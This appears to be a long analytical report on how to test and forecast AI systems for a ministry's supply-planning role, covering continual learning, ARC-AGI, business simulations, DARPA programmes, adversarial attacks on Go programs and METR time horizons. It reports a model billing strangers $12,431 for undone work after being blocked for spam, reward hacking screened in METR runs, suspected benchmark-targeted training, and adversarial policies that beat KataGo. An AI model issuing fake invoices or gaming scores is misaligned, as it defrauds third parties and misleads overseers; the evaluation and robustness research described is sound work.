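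### Learning quickly and keeping what is learned

Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* estimates that AI models learn only about one-millionth as efficiently as humans during training. After training, a model can learn much faster from examples in its context window. It may need only a few completed customs forms to fill in the next one correctly, but the lesson is lost when the session ends unless the agent stores it somewhere.

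Continual learning means improving with experience over a long period while keeping earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes each step of it with a short equation:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and s is whatever the agent stores outside the weights, such as notes, past cases and written procedures. The agent's new experience is e, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. Most agents now in use change only s.

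Developers have good reason to be cautious about changing a model's weights. A network's knowledge is spread over many shared weights, so adjusting them for a new task can destroy what the network learned about an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts such networks with the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately while the neocortex changes slowly. Freezing the weights also means that a ministry uses the same model it tested, although the model's stored notes can still change its behaviour.

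The best way to update a model depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. Rewriting only the model's instructions improved the financial results by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only self-distillation, in which the previous version of the model acts as a teacher for the next, ended with all three scores at or above their starting level.

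Such stability is a drawback when old knowledge has become false. The researchers also tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Distillation methods struggled to replace the old facts. Online reinforcement learning did better, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. At the port, a model should keep everything else it knows when it learns a new ally's customs rules, but it has to discard an old belief when it learns that a bridge has collapsed. Larger models may respond differently to these methods.

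An agent can improve a lot when only its stored material changes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights saved lessons from the verdicts and corrections it received as it worked. With the model Mistral Large, its success rate was 2.6 times that of a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. The saved lessons also helped a different model, so an organisation could pass one agent's experience on to its other agents.

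Asawa and colleagues found that agents with special memory systems generally did worse than agents that kept their whole history in the context window. This is compatible with the result above, because *Learning on the Job* compares memory with no learning at all, not with keeping everything. But Asawa and colleagues used sequences of only tens of problems each, and six months of port traffic would be much harder to keep in full.

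Asawa and colleagues also separated learning from prior ability. They ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. On a scale that ends at 1, a system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has achieved 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25 percent. The best system they tested averaged 25.4 percent.

Later and stronger models still had trouble in *Continual Learning Exam*, which contains 120 series of five professional assignments. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each before it can attempt the next. The best system, Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of all assignments and completed 23.3 percent of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt. These scores are low partly because one failure forfeits the rest of a series. An agent with a constant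 76 percent chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about the same share of all assignments. The test also doesn't include a run without memory for comparison, so some failures may come from poor work rather than poor learning.

### Planning, deception and physical action

An agent that plans over a long period has to accept some losses now for larger gains later. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 points to 36, but the second catches up at turn 640 and then stays ahead. If the port will reopen in a month, trying new routes may waste fuel, but in a two-year war it is probably essential.

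Current agents plan by writing out steps, passing some to subordinate agents and condensing their history when the context window fills up. Claude Fable 5.2's operating system shows how far this kind of planning can go in software. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, agents took actions that changed the conditions for their later steps. Both fine-tuning and a written playbook helped, but agents still succeeded less often as the number of steps grew.

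Software may be unusually well suited to training AI. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that models improve fastest where a computer can check the result and thousands of copies can practise on identical versions of the problem. Developers can copy a software project a thousand times, but they can't send a thousand agents through a real shop's checkout without the shop blocking them. The essay gives this as one reason models learned to use ordinary websites more slowly than they learned to code. A ministry can't rerun a real port closure. It can simulate one as often as it likes, but the simulated enemy will respond only in ways that its designers thought of.

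An agent that adapts quickly is easier to deceive. If the enemy ambushes every delivery on route A, the agent that averages its last ten trips will switch to B after about four ambushes, while the agent that averages all its trips will switch after 51. An enemy who knows that the agent has a short memory can therefore drive it off the better route with a few ambushes and then stop, and the agent may stay on B. Stored notes carry a similar risk because a false report in an agent's memory can influence its decisions long afterwards.

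Agents can defend themselves by using tools to check one source against another, unless the enemy has corrupted both. Asawa and colleagues' tests included poker against opponents whose strategies an agent could learn from experience, but their top-ranked system gained very little from it. Poker is only one game and a weak stand-in for military conflict, but the result gives no reason to assume that skill in uncontested settings will carry over to contested ones.

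Somebody or something must also move the cargo. A language model can do this by giving orders to people or by controlling machines, and in both cases it depends on reports and sensors to learn what happened. A physical mistake, such as a crane dropping a container, is harder to undo than a software mistake, which can often be fixed by restoring the previous version. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that robotics would soon start working much faster than people expected, as Transformer reports in *Teaching AI to learn*.

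### Whether scaling is enough

Some researchers expect larger models, with more data, more computation and gradual refinements, to overcome these weaknesses. Others think AI needs new designs.

Supporters of scaling base their case on its record. Sarma and colleagues note that models have improved predictably as computation increased by several orders of magnitude, and that supporters see no reason in principle why this should stop at any particular size. On a standard test of software repair, scores rose from 49 percent in October 2024 to 97 percent in July 2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

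Supporters also argue that continual learning would never require changing a model's weights if its context window could hold six months of experience, which is how long new employees often need to become useful. Asawa and colleagues got strong results by keeping the full history, and the frozen agent in *Learning on the Job* also succeeded. Both findings are encouraging for this view. Douglas went further and predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, but the October results from *Continual Learning Exam* suggest that this was too optimistic.

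On the other side, LeCun says that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an age of research, though with far bigger computers. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations.

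The port example supports their premise, because no earlier training could have taught a model which day the railway would close. But it shows only that an agent must keep learning, not that the learning has to change its weights. Even Sutton, a critic of present methods, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Both camps also have money at stake, since Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, and the large developers have spent heavily on scaling.

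The supply of training text is a more practical difficulty. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers hope to fill the gap with synthetic data, which models generate, but Sutton and Javed call it "a big mistake". Agents that learned from their daily work would have a new source of data, so progress in continual learning could also help scaling continue.

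Some sceptics make the stronger claim that present systems cannot invent the designs that would replace them, because this takes creative leaps that present systems do not reliably make. Models' progress in advanced mathematics has made this claim harder to believe.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. If a developer adds a better memory to a language model and it starts learning reliably on the job, one camp will call this a refinement and the other a new design. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train improve at unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long multi-step problems. The ministry could usefully adapt this test by checking whether each larger model abandons route A after fewer failed trips without raising more false alarms.

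## Testing a system in unfamiliar and contested settings

A larger model might abandon route A quickly because deliveries are failing, or because its developers trained it on a very similar exercise. The ministry would see the same behaviour in both cases. At the next port, with different roads and a different enemy, that training would be of little use. The ministry therefore needs a test that a model cannot pass just by repeating what worked in a similar exercise.

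### Designing the test

Developers train models on so much text that it often includes published test questions and answers, a problem called contamination. Suppose the ministry tests a model on 100 published exercises. Its training data included 30 of them, and it answers all 30 correctly, along with 60 percent of the other 70. It scores 72 percent, but on new exercises it would score 60. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination across widely used tests. They recommend hidden test sets under strict access controls, tests with new questions every month, and software that generates each case during testing.

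The ministry could generate ports this way, with random roads, stocks and harbour rules. But a model that practises on enough of a generator's output will also learn the assumptions of the person who wrote the generator. Some exercises should therefore come from people who did not help write it, such as retired supply officers who remember how past operations went wrong.

The rules should change partway through a run, at a moment that neither the system nor the human staff can predict. In some runs the rules should stay the same, because otherwise a system that always responds as if they had changed would appear good at detecting changes.

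Testers should also score the period after the change separately. Suppose an exercise lasts 30 days and the port closes after day 20. The system delivers 95 tonnes a day before the closure, 20 a day for the next five days, and 85 a day for the last five. The human staff deliver 80 a day before the closure and 60 a day after it. The system delivers more than the staff over the whole exercise (2,425 tonnes to 2,200) but less over the last ten days (525 to 600). If the forward units need at least 50 tonnes a day, the system's deliveries leave them short for five days.

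The staff in the comparison should do this work for a living, have time to practise on the exercise software and have a reason to try hard. Both sides need the same reports, deadline and budget. An AI system will usually finish its first plan early and may spend the remaining time drafting a hundred more, which is fair if it could do the same in a real closure. If the system can write and run its own programs, the staff should have their usual planning software. A second group of staff should work with the AI in human-AI teams, known as centaurs.

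Testers can easily count the tonnes delivered, but they need experienced officers to judge written plans. The officers shouldn't know who wrote each plan. AI prose is often easy to recognise, so testers should put all the plans into one format first.

Luck can decide a short test. If a system and a staff are equally good, the system has a 19 percent chance of winning at least four of five exercises. Its chance of winning at least 16 of 20, the same proportion, is about 0.6 percent. A lucky result is more likely when the ministry tests several products. If five vendors offer systems that are only as good as the staff, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them wins four or more of its five exercises and can truthfully advertise the result.

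Repeated runs also show how reliable a system is. One that copes with 80 percent of closures has only a 33 percent chance of coping with five in a row.

### ARC-AGI

The best-known tests of skill at unfamiliar tasks are the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which 316 people attempted the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. At the time of the survey, language models scored above 90 percent in many categories of a general knowledge test but below 20 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

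AI has since surpassed that result. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the tests, lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also holds a competition for systems that can run without internet access. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the competition's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026.

A test is saturated when the best systems all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, adds that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles can lose their value as developers train on data that targets them.

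ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to try things, work out what each action does, guess the goal and then reach it. There were 135 games at the launch in March 2026, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the foundation scored them. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

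with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 percent and not 10, so blind trial and error earns very little. Only actions that change the game count, which means that a model can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score.

Every frontier model scored below 1 percent at the launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported in the spring that models often mistook a new game for an old one. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about combinations of keys was Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Opus 4.7 learned that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before dipping it.

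GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent came in September, so the test had gone from almost impossible to saturated in less than six months.

The 99.9 percent depends on the software around the model, which developers call a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the other, the provider's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table shows how much the choice of harness affects scores on ARC-AGI-3.

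| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score overall. OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness then in use discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

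Chollet accepted part of this complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings available to all of a provider's customers and rules out any harness made for the benchmark. The distinction is sensible because, in an earlier trial with a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. A ministry should test a model with the memory and tools it would have in service, provided nobody has adapted them to the test.

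ARC Prize (2026) said when it launched the games that humans score 100 percent. People did solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. Someone who finished every level but took 44 percent more actions than the baseline would get about that score. At launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players.

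For its later analysis of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize compared the model with the median player among those who completed each level. The players came from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation had not selected for skill at puzzles. With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels. This is strong evidence that the model explores these games more efficiently than ordinary people, but the analysis did not compare it with experts.

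Keeping a test's games hidden does not entirely rule out preparation, because a developer can still train a model on similar games without using the hidden ones. Claude Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and scored 30.2 percent when the record was 7.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on a private set of puzzle games called Witness, where the model improved much less on its predecessor. On one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. On another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on puzzles of the same type, though it cannot show what data Anthropic used.

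ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and notes that the games have fixed, deterministic rules and closed goals. One game has guards and patrols, but they do not study the player or invent new tactics, as an enemy at the port would.

### Ten domains and an office

The ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues tests the breadth of a system's abilities rather than how it handles novelty. Each domain is worth ten points. GPT-5 scored ten in mathematics, ten in reading and writing, seven in on-the-spot reasoning, four in visual processing and three in speed. It scored zero in storing long-term memories, a weakness that can't be seen from its total of 57 out of 100.

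Much stronger models have been released since October 2025, so this score is now mainly useful as a record of where models stood then. The method still helps a ministry decide what to test next, although most of its tasks are short and separate.

Epoch AI's November 2026 test came closer to real work. Epoch took the tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met its standard for employees, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the marks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

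The test was demanding because the models had to satisfy people who do the job every day. It also covered work without a simple right answer, unlike METR's time horizons, which rest largely on software tasks. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. Exam questions would barely reveal these failures, because the examiner has already decided what matters.

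Epoch's graders know how their colleagues like things done, and an outsider, human or machine, may lose marks for not knowing. The ministry would have the same problem if its own staff marked a vendor's system, but it could reduce the problem by giving the same tasks to some competent officers from another service. It should not save money by letting a model do the marking, at least not alone, because Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

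### Putting a model in charge of a business

Running a business is a useful test because it takes a long time and the owner never has all the facts. Researchers at Princeton University built a simulation called CEO-Bench, in which an AI agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and decides on prices, advertising, research spending and much else. It never directly sees how satisfied its customers are. Competitors keep raising customers' expectations, and many mistakes only show up weeks later, when customers cancel.

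Most of the models went bankrupt, and nearly all of them did worse than a simple set of rules with no AI. That comparison is the most useful result of the test, because without it a reader might have blamed the difficulty of the market. Any ministry that tests a planning system should also test a simple rule, such as "send everything by the route with the best record over the last ten trips". If the system can't beat the rule, the ministry doesn't need to compare it with a human staff.

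Real markets contain obstacles that the designers of a simulation might not think of. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Most of the models chose to sleep for much of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

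Measuring revenue alone would have missed the fake invoices. Similar behaviour would matter a great deal to a ministry, because an agent that fails to move fuel through the proper channels might start making unauthorised promises to harbour masters. Testers should decide in advance which actions are forbidden and count violations separately from successes.

Stronger models did better in December, but all 15 of their businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the research company Andon Labs in which three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned cold emails. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini 4 Neon's made one sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because its businesses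 lost the least, an average of $89, although they made no sales.

An agent that did nothing would have beaten Astra. The ranking by profit rewarded caution because 77 hours is too short for most new businesses to recover what they spend on advertising. The test had no human comparison group, and plenty of capable founders would lose money in their first three days. It therefore gives little evidence about whether people would do better, but it shows that a score can favour the wrong behaviour when the test ends too soon. At the port, a ten-day exercise would lower a system's score for repairing a railway if the benefits would not come until week six.

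### DARPA's work on novelty and lifelong learning

Defence researchers were studying unannounced changes well before the current models existed. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began SAIL-ON, a programme on open-world novelty. Some teams built agents and others devised the changes, so that the agents' designers could not prepare for them. The agents played games including Monopoly, a variant of Minecraft and one similar to Angry Birds.

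A trial began with ordinary rounds. At some point the evaluators changed an object, a rule or the physics of the game, and left the change in place. They recorded whether the agent noticed, how often it gave a false alarm, and how its performance after the change compared with that of a baseline agent. This is very close to the test the ministry needs, because the agent isn't told when the change will start, and noticing and coping are scored separately.

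HYDRA, one of the programme's agents, had an explicit model of how its game worked. When events stopped matching its predictions, it looked for a small change to the model that would explain them. This let it adapt quickly to some kinds of novelty. But its designers had to write a model of each game by hand, which would be a huge task for a port and all its railways, suppliers and enemies.

A separate DARPA programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, began in 2017 and studied what happens to a system's old skills when it learns new ones. Its evaluators gave systems a sequence of tasks and returned to the earlier ones later. Suppose a system scores 80 at planning rail deliveries, but only 60 after learning to plan shipping. It has lost a quarter of its rail performance. If it learned shipping in 100 exercises where a new system needs 200, its earlier training has also helped it learn the new task.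 The evaluators measured both effects and compared each system with a specialist trained on one task.

These programmes mostly compared machines with each other, so they did not show that any system adapts better than people. The agents they tested are also out of date. The programmes' methods are less dated, and the learning tests from Asawa and colleagues and from *Continual Learning Exam* now place similar demands on agents built from language models.

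### Fighter aircraft and racing drones

In August 2020, an AI agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Both flew simulated F-16s at close range and could use only guns, and the simulator determined which shots hit. The agent also received exact information about the other aircraft's position and movement, which no pilot has in a real fight. It often won by firing head-on at very close range, a tactic that training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

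This was a fair win under the simulation's rules, but the simulation left out much of what Clausewitz called friction, the many small difficulties that make simple things hard in war. Sensors fail, radio messages arrive late, and pilots want to survive. To test AI agents in real flight, DARPA and the US Air Force moved them to the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the aircraft flew its first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 without disclosing a winner, so they show that AI can fly a dogfight safely, but not whether it fights better than a human pilot.

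In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues describe Swift, a system that raced a real drone against three human champions in a hall with seven gates. The drones had the same shape, weight and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise on the track. The first to complete three laps won each race. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

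Swift had a motion sensor, while the pilots could not feel the drone move, but its camera delivered fewer images per second than theirs. To deal with friction, Swift's designers flew the real drone, measured how its sensors and movements differed from the simulation, and retrained the system with those differences included. Even so, Swift relied on the hall looking roughly as it had during training, and it could not recover from a crash as a pilot sometimes can.

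In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single forward-facing camera, beat human champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi on a track its developers had not built. The gates did not move, however, and the human opponents were trying to fly faster, not to trick the drone into hitting a wall. Races like these give a ministry good reason to believe that AI can outperform experts at fast physical control, but much less reason to believe that it can outperform them at choosing a route when someone is preparing an ambush.

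### Staff plans and wargames

The US Air Force has compared AI with human staff in a series of experiments called DASH. Participants received battle-management problems and had to propose courses of action, which are outline plans for a commander to choose from. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said AI had generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the AI's plans were viable.

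The Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best machine system's solutions in a later round, DASH-3, were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of people's solutions. The people took about 19 minutes.

If this result holds up, the old view of machines as fast but careless no longer fits this kind of work. The result is narrower than it first appears, because it compares the best of several machine systems, at 97 percent, with the human participants as a group, at 48 percent. The best human crew might have done much better. A buyer would also want to know whether the judges could tell which plans came from machines, and whether people had their normal time and software.

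More importantly, a viable plan, with the right aircraft and enough fuel, can still fail because the enemy expected it. The ministry could test for this by playing out a sample of plans from both sides against a team that tries to defeat them.

Wargames include opponents, but few measure which player is better. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but differed significantly on individual actions. There was no answer key, so agreement with the experts was not a reliable measure of how good the models' decisions were.

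Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play through 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. He reported in early 2026 that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of them. This is worrying for anyone who might ask a model for advice in a crisis, but it doesn't show that people would have been more restrained in the same game. No people played it, and players often take risks in a game that they would avoid in life.

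### What amateurs did to a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Nearly everyone who knew its record would have expected it to beat an amateur every time.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that a superhuman Go program can lose to a much weaker player trained to beat it. They trained a second program by having it play a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo repeatedly and rewarding it for winning. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to amateurs. It got KataGo to surround a small group of its stones, then surrounded the ring that KataGo had formed. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late.

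People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned it from the program's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer while playing.

A system can have an excellent record despite a serious weakness. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one unusual kind of position, where it always loses. If that position arises in one of every 200 ordinary games, the program wins 99.5 percent of the time, and a test of 100 games has a 61 percent chance of missing the weakness. But an opponent who knows how to create the position wins nearly every game, so the average score against ordinary opponents doesn't show how the program will perform against an adversary who looks for weaknesses.

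KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this and other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A newly trained attacker still beat the updated program in 91 percent of games. The researchers also put a program through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a new attacker beat it in 81 percent of games. When they replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design, the attacker's win rate was 78 percent. The defences worked against some known attacks, but new attackers found other ways to beat each one.

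This result may not apply directly to the port. The attackers could practise for millions of games against a copy that never changed, an opportunity a wartime enemy would rarely have. A system that learns during a campaign might also detect the trick after losing two convoys to it, as a human officer probably would. But the trick against KataGo also worked on other leading Go programs that the attackers had never trained against, so an enemy might be able to practise on a commercial model similar to the ministry's instead of the ministry's own. Go is also a tidy game in which both players see the whole board, so the designers of a supply system would have many more weaknesses to find and repair.

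The ministry should therefore hire people whose only job is to beat the system, give them AI tools and let them practise against a copy for weeks. It should report the system's worst result against them alongside its average. After each repair, they should search for weaknesses afresh, not just check that their old tricks have stopped working. Human staff should face the same treatment, since an enemy can exploit people's habits too. If the staff lose 20 percent of contested exercises and the system loses 80 percent, a higher average in ordinary exercises does not justify putting the system in charge.

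### A checklist for claims that a system outperforms people

An official can put these questions to a vendor, or to anyone else who makes such a claim:

- Which people did the system beat, and were they used to the task and the software?
- Could the developers have trained it on these tasks, or on others of the same type?
- Did the rules change without warning, and what was the score after the change?
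- Did both sides have the same information, time, tools and budget, and would the system have the same harness in service?
- Who judged the results, and did the judges know which were the machine's?
- How many runs were there, and is the published figure the average or the best of several?
- Would a simple rule, or doing nothing, have scored as well?
- Did the system do anything forbidden on the way to its score?
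- What did the simulator leave out, and has anyone repeated the test in the field?
- How did the system do against skilled opponents who had time to look for its weaknesses?

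## Forecasting from measured trends and models of AI research

A port exercise shows what a system can do on the day of the test, but the ministry also wants to know when a better system will arrive. Apart from surveying experts or consulting prediction markets, forecasters have two main methods. They can extend a trend in past test results, or they can model how computing power, researchers and AI itself combine to produce better AI.

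### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed it because ordinary benchmark scores have no clear meaning outside the test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that benchmarks also saturate too fast for any one of them to support a long trend line. Human working time puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, so the same chart can include GPT-2, which failed every task that takes a person more than a minute, and models that write whole programs.

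METR first times people on each task. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one slow person. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours of work instead of five.

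An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without really doing the task. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is 50 percent. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80 percent chance on two-hour tasks and a 20 percent chance on 32-hour tasks. It reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about five minutes or less. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, but not 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

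Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The newest figures, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), are based on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On these tasks, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons double about every 3.6 months.

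The 27-hour figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also counts only tasks that are hard to split up. Checking a thousand customs forms is therefore a short task repeated a thousand times. Restoring supply after a port closure is a long task because each rerouted convoy changes the options for the next.

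### Extending the trend

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. Reaching a target of T hours takes log₂(T/27) doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time and counting from November 2026 gives a date.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | About September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
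| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

An error in the starting point shifts every date by the same amount. If the true horizon is only 13.5 hours, each date is one doubling time later, which is 3.6 months on the faster trend. Errors in the doubling time affect the dates for longer tasks more, so the two columns differ by about nine months for a work-month and by 21 months for a work-year.

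More recent evidence supports the faster rate. Growth from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 means an average doubling time of 4.2 months, although METR changed the tasks in between. METR's original projection that models would reach a work-month between late 2028 and early 2031 now looks slow (Infobae, *Inteligencia artificial*, 2025).

Simple extrapolation has had at least one modest success. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a prediction of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. It concludes that the prediction was too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours and came out only two and a half months after a model with about five. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, although the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

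Nobody knows how long the trend will last. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, is harder to rule out. Its early part looks exponential, so the data give almost no information about where it would flatten.

### Why a work-year is not AGI

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and repeated attempts might not help much. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50 percent to only 58. The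 rate would rise to 75 percent if every attempt at every task had an independent 50 percent chance of success.

The tasks also differ from most jobs because they come mainly from software and are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The method does not require tasks to include an opponent or rules that change.

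METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the horizon for supply planning is one-hundredth of that for software, or about 16 minutes. If it also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-month in about September 2029, two years after the software horizon does. If it doubles every seven months instead, it will get there in spring 2032. The ministry could replace the hypothetical 16 minutes with a measured figure by timing its own officers and running a model on the same problems.

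The November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Results from inside OpenAI show how much performance on tests and in daily work can differ. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. If these figures lie on a curve like METR's, the task length at which agents succeed half the time was just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. That length doubled roughly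 every five months, but it is still less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

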